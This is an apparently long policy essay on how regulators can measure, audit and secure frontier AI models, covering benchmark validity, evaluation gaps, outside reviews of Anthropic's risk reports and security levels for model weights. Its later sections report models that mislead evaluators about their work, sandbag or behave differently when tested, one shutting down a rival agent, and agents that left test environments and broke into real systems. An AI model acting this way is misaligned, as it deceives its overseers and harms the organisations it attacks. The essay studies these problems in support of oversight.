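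The grading method also had a large effect. Whether another AI model graded the answers was a better predictor of how similar two benchmarks were than whether they were meant to measure the same ability.

Safety tests that disagree are not necessarily bad. Desai and colleagues compare them with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may likewise cover several things, in which case a law should specify which it means. The study left out tests that need human graders or several rounds of interaction, so it provides little evidence about long tasks such as a simulated break-in.

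### One ability or several

If all abilities rise together, a regulator could use one general score without worrying about the labels. Kearns (2025), who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tested something close to this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The study applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. Psychologists use this statistical method on human test scores to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain many results.

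A standard version of the method found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. This factor rose with the number of weights in a model, so it seemed partly to measure size. Kearns then built a version that accounted for size and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with a curve. This version found three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%, but using the curve without size produced almost the same three. Whether models seem to have one main ability or several therefore depends a good deal on a statistical choice, and legislators can't count on the data for a list of separate capabilities to regulate.

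Kearns also tried to predict scores on a task the method hadn't seen. For each task, Kearns used the weakest 80% of models to estimate how the estimated abilities related to the score, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. A regulator faces much the same problem when it judges a new frontier model from experience with older ones. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Kearns's method reduced this to 1.16 and the best earlier method to 1.47, but the difference between those two could easily be chance. All three methods did worse on average for the strongest models than for the weaker ones.

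### Tests that age

Even a valid benchmark stops being useful once most good models get nearly everything right. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best models scored below 10%. By September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed 57.2% for OpenAI's model and 65.0% for Anthropic's. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The 2026 models could use tools, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the early ones, but the rise is still large. If a legislature had defined an exceptional model in early 2025 as one that scored 50%, the threshold would have seemed remote, yet rival companies passed it within two years.

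Newer tests don't necessarily last longer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, as were 42.9% of those less than two years old.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. That may be all a regulator needs if the law only depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the score doesn't show how far past the threshold the model is, and the test can't distinguish it from a more capable model, which would also score 100%.

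Test makers change their tests, which causes problems for any law that refers to a score. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its overall index three times in about a week in September 2026. It dropped a saturated science test, added other tests, and raised the share of hidden questions from 20% to 45% so that models couldn't do well by memorising answers.

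| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

The changes were sensible, but a law with a 60-point threshold would have covered both models at the start of the week and neither at the end, even though the models had not changed. A law that relies on an index therefore has to name a version, and that version will become outdated.

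### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. In autumn 2026, Epoch compared models on its staff's own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, both averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

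Newer versions of the two models came out in the next few weeks and led the index with roughly equal scores. On real tasks, however, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate real ability. Test makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. Epoch's own evidence is limited because it comes from a few tasks at one small research organisation, and the gap might differ at another employer. Still, it offers a comparison with actual use, which most benchmarks lack.

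Another test of real work gives a much lower figure. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects such as architecture and video editing, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. A labour ministry would think AI far more capable if it looked at Humanity's Last Exam than if it looked at these freelance projects.

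General scores also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An official worried about automated hacking would probably care more about the software engineering scores.

### A hospital, a bank and a police force

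Measurement gets harder when a regulator has to judge a general model across all its uses. Suppose the model shared by the hospital, the bank and the police force scores 90%, 95% and 94% for quality in those three uses, and an update changes the scores to 97%, 96% and 89%. The average rises from 93% to 94% although the police reports get worse, so a police regulator who saw only the overall score would think the update was an improvement.

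Some uses of AI have no agreed score. Relins and Birks (2026) argue this in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, drawing on British policing. A face-matching system is either right or wrong about a pair of photographs, but a summary of a witness statement can contain only true sentences and still mislead a detective by leaving something out or stressing the wrong detail. Experienced officers may disagree about whether a summary is good. Relins and Birks also cite research in which AI models wrote code that passed automatic checks but was often still unfit for use, although code ought to be among the easiest things to mark.

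They add that findings no longer carry over from one police force to another. A study of face matching in one force is useful to others because the task is the same, but a study of one force's report-writing tool is much less useful to a force that uses different instructions and records and a newer version of the model. They therefore recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

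That recommendation may be right for policing, but the argument for it is too sweeping for other uses. A hospital can count how many patient summaries omit a recorded drug allergy, even though nobody can define a perfect summary. A police force can count how many reports contain a detail that doesn't appear in the recording. Both counts measure failures that a regulator has good reason to care about, though they don't measure overall quality. The sector's regulator is best placed to choose which failures to count.

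### Testing the model, the product or the setting

A tester can examine the model itself, the product that somebody built on it, or the way people use the product.

| What to test | Example | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Can it explain how to exploit a software flaw? | What better tools or instructions would let it do |
| The product | How often does the hospital's software omit an allergy? | How rushed staff use the summaries |
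| The setting | Do patients get fewer wrong drugs after the hospital adopts it? | Rare disasters, and anything outside that hospital |

Laws on frontier AI mostly rely on tests of the model, which are necessary to catch a danger before release. Relins and Birks also favour focusing on the model because its faults carry over into every product built on it. But a model's score depends on the software around it. The latest rise in Remote Labor Index scores came from newer models with stronger supporting software, so it can't all be credited to the models. A developer that tests with weak software may understate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

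Tests that put AI agents in realistic settings can mismeasure what the agents can do. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the right result was to leave the booking unchanged. Testers also often use another AI model to play the customer. Researchers who compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

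Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 80% when an AI simulates the user and 75% when another AI marks the result, it keeps 42% overall, so three fairly good components can make a poor test. This model is rough, because nobody has measured all three losses for any benchmark, and they may not be independent.

### The risks that laws name

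Lawmakers have listed dangers faster than scientists have found ways to measure them. In a review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, Khan points out that testers have no agreed method even for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have no accepted measure at all for loss of control or for self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI).

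| Risk | What testers can do now | What they haven't settled |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Count the flaws a model can find or exploit | How scores relate to real break-ins |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Test a model's knowledge, and how much it helps novices | How much help is too much |
| Harmful manipulation | Measure how far a model changes people's minds | Where persuasion becomes harmful |
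| Loss of control | Test parts of it, such as copying itself to another computer | Any accepted overall measure |
| Self-improvement | Count the code AI writes, or score it on research tasks | Any accepted overall measure |

Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 questions from public benchmarks by the model capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% tested whether models make things up and 31.2% tested how reliably they perform. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the abilities most closely tied to loss of control. Developers and government bodies test some of these abilities privately, but no regulator could assemble a measure of them from what is public.

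Self-improvement is hard to measure because the numbers that are easy to collect are poor proxies. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time in an AI research project, and AI now writes 90% of the code ten times as fast as a person would. The project then takes about 84% as long, so research goes only about 1.2 times as fast. A company could truthfully report either the 90% or the 1.2 and leave very different impressions. A regulator wants to know the effect on research as a whole, which requires estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI.

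Loss of control involves both an ability and a tendency. Testers can find out whether a model is able to copy itself out of an isolated network by asking it to try. Whether it would do so unprompted is harder to test, because testers can't run every situation in which it might, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Some newer benchmarks do cover these topics. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) includes self-improvement, alignment and cybersecurity among its 11 fields, and the best model scores 12% overall. But one research firm wrote the test, and it is far from being a measure that developers and governments accept.

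Whoever writes the accepted measure will have a great deal of power. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with developers to create methods for tracking self-improvement, using figures the developers supply. Khan observes that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law based on industry's benchmarks would in effect be industry's own regime. She would accept industry's advice, but wants CAISI to publish the methods, have independent experts validate them, and make the final decisions itself.

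Agreement may also take years. A 2022 law requires American companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents count.

### Acting on rough measures

Regulators have often acted on poor measures and improved them later, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with airborne particles. The Apgar score is also crude, but doctors still find it useful. AI developers have also made decisions based on inconclusive tests, as Anthropic did when it chose the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

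How accurate a measure must be depends on what the law does with the result. Suppose 20 new models appear in a year and four are dangerous. A rough test flags 90% of the dangerous models, but also 25% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 3.6 dangerous models and four harmless ones. If a flag leads to a closer examination, the test is useful because it saves the regulator from examining the other 12 or so. If a flag leads to a ban, the law blocks more harmless models than dangerous ones.

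Some rules don't depend on measuring how dangerous a model is. Of the proposals in OpenAI's blueprint, Khan thinks Congress could start soonest with published safety frameworks and transparency reports, since developers already produce them and SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice provide templates. Rules on protecting unreleased model weights can also take effect before anyone agrees on a test for loss of control.

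Counts of actual harm could improve cyber tests, as they did the particle rules, if investigators recorded which models criminals had used. Tests for pandemic weapons and loss of control will be corrected this way only after a catastrophe, if at all, so a poor first measure of those risks is more likely to last.

Governments have started building institutions that could write better tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with five American developers, and Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. The roadmap recommends testing throughout a system's life and fitting tests to each company's place in the supply chain, which would help address the differences between models, products and settings.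 It covers how to organise the work more fully than which tests to use.

Outside groups are also beginning to review benchmarks. In October 2026 Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks, rating one as verified and three as flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on another four because their makers hadn't released enough information.

A regulator could do something similar before putting any test into a rule. Desai and colleagues have published every model's answers to every question in their study, so the maker of a new bias test can run it on some of the same models and see whether it agrees with other bias tests or just measures reasoning again. The original study took about 1,050 hours on a single advanced chip, which would cost a few thousand dollars at a few dollars an hour. This check works only where there are other tests to compare with, so it would help least with loss of control.

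## Whether outsiders can validate what developers claim

A developer can measure its model's behaviour correctly and still be wrong that the model is safe. Suppose the developer of the hospital's note-summarising model tests it on 10,000 old patient records and finds that ten summaries omit a drug allergy. Anyone who repeats the test gets the same result, so the measurement is sound. But the hospital's own records may be longer and messier, and doctors who have read hundreds of good summaries may stop opening the original file. The test would then understate the danger to patients. To validate the claim that the model is safe, someone other than the developer has to show that it holds in the hospital.

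Anthropic made a similar point about safety tests in November 2026, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals but leave a person in crisis without help. A model may also handle the first message well and give a dangerous answer by the fifth, because people often get harmful information by asking for a little more each time.

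### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how useful or dangerous they turn out to be afterwards. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, and within weeks of release millions of people try things no tester thought of. Customers also connect the model to tools and software that the developer never tested with it.

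Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes developers' claims harder for outsiders to validate. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. It may also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models that recognise tests and behave well during them weaken any rule that lets a company release a model once it has passed a test. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous tendency, such as disabling the software that monitors it. The test catches 90% of these models and never flags a harmless one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches only 45% of the dangerous models, and a model that passes has almost a 6% chance of being dangerous. If all the dangerous models recognise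 it, the chance is 10%, the same as without the test. The regulator sees a pass in all three cases and can't tell which one applies.

A failed test shows that a model can misbehave, so a law can reasonably block a model that fails. But it is a mistake to treat a pass as enough without monitoring after release or an outside check on how the developer got its result.

### What an outsider examines

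Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using information the public can't see. Brundage's institute, AVERI, exists to promote such audits, and his co-authors include staff of the evaluation group METR. An outside assessment usually goes something like this:

1. The company and the assessor agree on which claims to check, how long the work will take and what the assessor may publish.
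2. The company gives the assessor access to models, documents or staff.
3. The assessor runs tests, reads records and interviews people.
4. The assessor compares this evidence with the claims and drafts a report.
5. The company corrects factual errors and asks for the removal of secrets.
6. The assessor publishes its conclusions, ideally stating what the company removed and whether it mattered.

Developers have a good deal of power over the terms of an outside assessment and its final text. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

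An assessor can test a model or a product built on it, and can also examine how the company behaves. Only someone who looked inside the company could find out whether staff use an unreleased model without its safeguards, or whether anyone reads the alerts when the model does something odd. A model can do harm before any customer has it. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an agent, built on two OpenAI models, that had left its closed test environment.

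What the assessor can establish depends mostly on access.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What the assessor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Question the model as any customer would | What the model can do if its safeguards fail |
| The model without safeguards | Test its full abilities | That the company tested and released the same version |
| Weights and training records | Study the model's inner workings, retrain it, and see what it learned from | How the company uses it internally |
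| Internal records and staff | Compare the company's claims with its logs and decisions | That the company hasn't withheld any records |

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They recommend this as the minimum for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. They say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Auditors at those levels would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

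That leaves regulators without a method for the case they worry about most, a company that deliberately misleads them. The two feasible levels would still catch honest mistakes, which are common.

### Safety cases

An outsider also needs a definite claim to check. One way to get it is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

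The best-known safety cases come from the offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to write a safety case for each installation. Britain, which already had similar rules for nuclear sites and large chemical works, made this a legal duty in 1992. The operator had to identify what could cause a major accident, explain how it controlled each danger, and persuade the regulator to accept the argument. Under the older system, an operator could satisfy a list of detailed requirements without anyone asking whether the platform as a whole was safe.

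Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models work in a similar way. The section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, has eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting undetected, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably stop some kinds of harm in time. Several claims rest on narrower ones, so a critic can accept one step and dispute another. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

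Arguments of this kind can look stronger than they are when the pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose a developer runs four checks for a hidden flaw and each misses it half the time. If the checks are independent, all four miss it about 6% of the time. But if they all depend on watching how the model behaves, a model that recognises tests could get past all four, and the chance of missing the flaw would be close to a half. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

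A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with outside advisers taking part. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and so missed the dangers the safety case was meant to find. AI developers have a much shorter record, but after several releases without a catastrophe they could easily make the same assumption.

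### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 show what outside review can currently achieve. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts and internal material, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview staff. The reviewers thought their methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process. METR (2026) found in May that the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

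Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. The 186-page report covered February to July 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the behaviour behind the change. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent in an experiment where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. It also sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work.

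In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR made only minor wording changes and clarifications, and changed a point of methodology.

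METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

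A reader who sees only that METR "agreed" would misunderstand the review. METR's conclusion rests on the models being weak, so it is not evidence that the safeguards work. It will hold only while models stay weak, and Anthropic and its competitors are working hard to make them stronger.

After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But an outsider with only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. This is fairly direct evidence that publishing some of the evidence can't replace giving outsiders access to the rest.

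The reviewers read Anthropic's account of its evidence, so they couldn't find an incident that the company had missed. Anthropic had missed one that summer. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet, and disclosed three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

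Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as severe. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts. Auditors will therefore have to use AI to review records on this scale. If they use the developer's own model, they have to trust it to report accurately on other models from the same developer. They would do better to use a model from a different company, or at least to check a random sample by hand.

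### More access, and its price

METR got much more access for a second review, which it published on 5 November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how far AI had sped up the company's own research. They concluded that progress there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR and Anthropic had looked at much of the same evidence, yet they disagreed about whether a threshold in the company's safety framework had been reached.

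Other researchers can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk. This is a serious reason, and it will apply to many of the most important findings. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small speed-up. Outsiders can't tell whether this reflects a real difference between the companies or a difference in their data.

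In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded outside evaluators and compared them with bank supervisors. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are to have this access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check the company. METR works out of a research centre that also hosts some people from AI companies, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at those companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated a client's staff would usually have to withdraw.

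METR has been open about these problems. It takes no money from AI developers. It disclosed that one of the November report's co-authors had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it now requires recusal after such an offer. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should help with staffing. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't send its examiners away when it dislikes a finding, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Congress could fix that by writing access into law, as the FRONTIER Act would for its licensed verifiers.

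### A product that keeps changing

METR's October review assessed the risk from Anthropic's models as of July. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.1 when the review appeared, and it released Fable 5.2 less than three weeks after the review. Neither METR nor Anthropic was slow by the standards of most industries.

Suppose a verifier examines a model every six months, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act would allow, and the developer updates it every two months. Customers would spend four of every six months using a version the verifier hadn't examined. Some updates would be trivial, but finding out which takes a fair amount of testing.

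A model's permissions can also change without an update. The hospital's supplier might let the model order drugs as well as summarise notes, or the bank might connect it to customers' accounts. The model's mistakes could then directly affect drug orders or accounts, and the developer might not hear of either change. A verifier's judgement that the model was safe for writing summaries wouldn't cover ordering drugs, though the hospital might well cite it as if it did.

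Brundage and colleagues accept that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw it automatically when a condition fails. For example, a conclusion about a hospital's model might lapse if anyone let the model act without a doctor's approval. Auditors would look closely but rarely at things that change slowly, such as who makes safety decisions at the company. They would review each major release or serious incident when it happened, and use software to watch continuously for changes in the model's behaviour.

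This would work fairly well inside a developer, which can see its own updates. It works less well across a supply chain, because no single auditor sees all of it. In the EU, the AI Office supervises models and the systems that a model's own developer builds on them, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The AI Office's examiner might never visit a hospital, and the hospital's inspector can't examine the model. The AI Act helps by letting a business that builds on someone else's model complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken its duties, for instance by withholding technical information, as the legal site Mondaq explains. So the supplier of the hospital's software could report that an update had made the summaries worse and that the developer wouldn't explain why. That depends on the supplier noticing the problem and being willing to annoy a company it relies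 on.

### The AI Office's first requests

Unlike METR, the AI Office can compel developers to answer questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported on them by the 26th.

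In one set of requests, officials asked about safety and security, including how developers use independent evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The monitoring questions went beyond the pre-release tests that the evaluation gap undermines. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of these requests, though its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

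A written answer has the same limitation as the document METR read in October, since officials learn only what the company knows and chooses to write down. A company that misleads the Commission can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. That should discourage lying, but officials still won't learn about incidents the company hasn't found.

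If the answers aren't enough, the Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can then require changes or restrict the model's sale in the EU. On paper, these powers are stronger than any METR has.

It is unclear whether officials can use the power well. In September the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so that it wouldn't have to rely on developers' information alone. In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. Having its own test environment would free the Office from the developer's choice of tests, but a model could still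 recognise the Office's tests.

### Can AI auditing grow up like financial auditing?

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders can validate developers' claims, given effort. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists they hire to break into their networks, so the confidentiality problem can be solved. Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. They also propose accreditation, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that don't leave them dependent on the firms they examine.

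That history gives no reason to expect quick results. American law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, but Congress did not set up the body that inspects the auditors until almost 70 years later.

A deeper objection is that the science needed to check developers' claims is missing, which better institutions wouldn't fix. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published an argument that current assessments of whether models have good aims are less reliable than developers claim. Models can probably recognise the tests and might deliberately do badly, and testers may not have drawn out their full abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the evaluation of AI systems, safety assessment and secure testing facilities as research priorities.

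A financial auditor can check a company's cash balance without relying on the company's honesty, but only by asking the bank directly. When the German payments firm Wirecard collapsed in 2020, €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out not to exist, and its auditor had reportedly gone several years without getting confirmation directly from the bank. An AI auditor who wants to know whether a model would sabotage its developer has no comparable independent source. The evidence all comes from the model's behaviour and from inner workings that researchers can only partly interpret.

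I'd put the dividing line between two sorts of claim.

Claims about what a company does, such as that it ran the tests it promised, that a safeguard is switched on or that someone reads the alerts, are much like the claims accountants check. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, and it raised its earlier rating of that risk. An auditor with access to the logs could have looked for such a gap without any new science. The four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests happened after Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the machines. An auditor could have checked the connection.

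For now, the sceptics are probably right to doubt that outsiders can validate claims about what a model would do in a situation nobody has tried. METR could agree that risk was low in October largely because the models' abilities were limited. As models improve, reviewers will have to rely more on evidence about the models' aims, where the methods are weakest.

Researchers could test how reliable outside audits are by planting flaws in models. One team trains a hidden aim into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden aim, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. One exercise with four teams proves little, but regulators could run many. If auditors found 18 of 20 planted flaws, their true success rate would probably be between 70% and 97%.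 If they found only six, companies should not be allowed to rely on their approval.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so detecting the planted ones would be encouraging but not conclusive. Regulators could also give separate audit teams the same model and records and see whether they reach the same verdict. After each serious incident, they could check whether an earlier audit had flagged the weakness behind it. In July METR set out the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need. If audits regularly flagged such weaknesses beforehand, the comparison with financial auditing would be much stronger.

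## Whether models, safeguards and evidence can be secured

An audit covers one set of weights running with certain safeguards, and the auditor depends on records that the company kept. If the Secretary of Commerce used the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model, the developer could switch it off on its own servers within minutes. But the order wouldn't stop anyone from running a copy that a spy had stolen the month before, or copies that people had downloaded if the developer had published the weights. A company's promise to block questions about weapons doesn't bind someone who runs a copy without the filter. And if somebody has altered the logs, an inspector can read all of them and still come to the wrong conclusion.

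Most rules lawmakers have proposed for frontier models put duties on the developer, and those duties become much less effective once somebody else has the model. Laws about uses remain more effective, because a ban on fraud applies to a thief as well as to the developer's customers.

### Five levels of protection for weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights. It also sets out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

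| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

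A law could refer to these levels fairly easily. They describe attackers instead of equipment, so they should go out of date more slowly than a list of required software. A regulator could test a company's claim to have reached SL3 by hiring ten professional hackers for a few months, but that method would not work for SL5.

AI may change how much protection each security level gives in practice. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If one person with good AI agents can do what used to take ten professionals, a data centre that could keep out lone hackers in 2024 may no longer be able to.

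One mundane weakness is where the weights are stored. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept them on researchers' own computers, though they would probably scale this back. Keeping the weights inside a data centre lets a company limit how fast data can leave. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 18 days to copy a file that size.

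According to the same FAR.AI speaker, the companies don't publicly state which level they have reached. They are more open about which attackers they aim to stop. Anthropic designed the security standard it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state hackers who single the company out, which makes it roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels from SL2, for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, to SL4, for models that could automate AI research. Outsiders can't tell from either document whether the company meets its aim.

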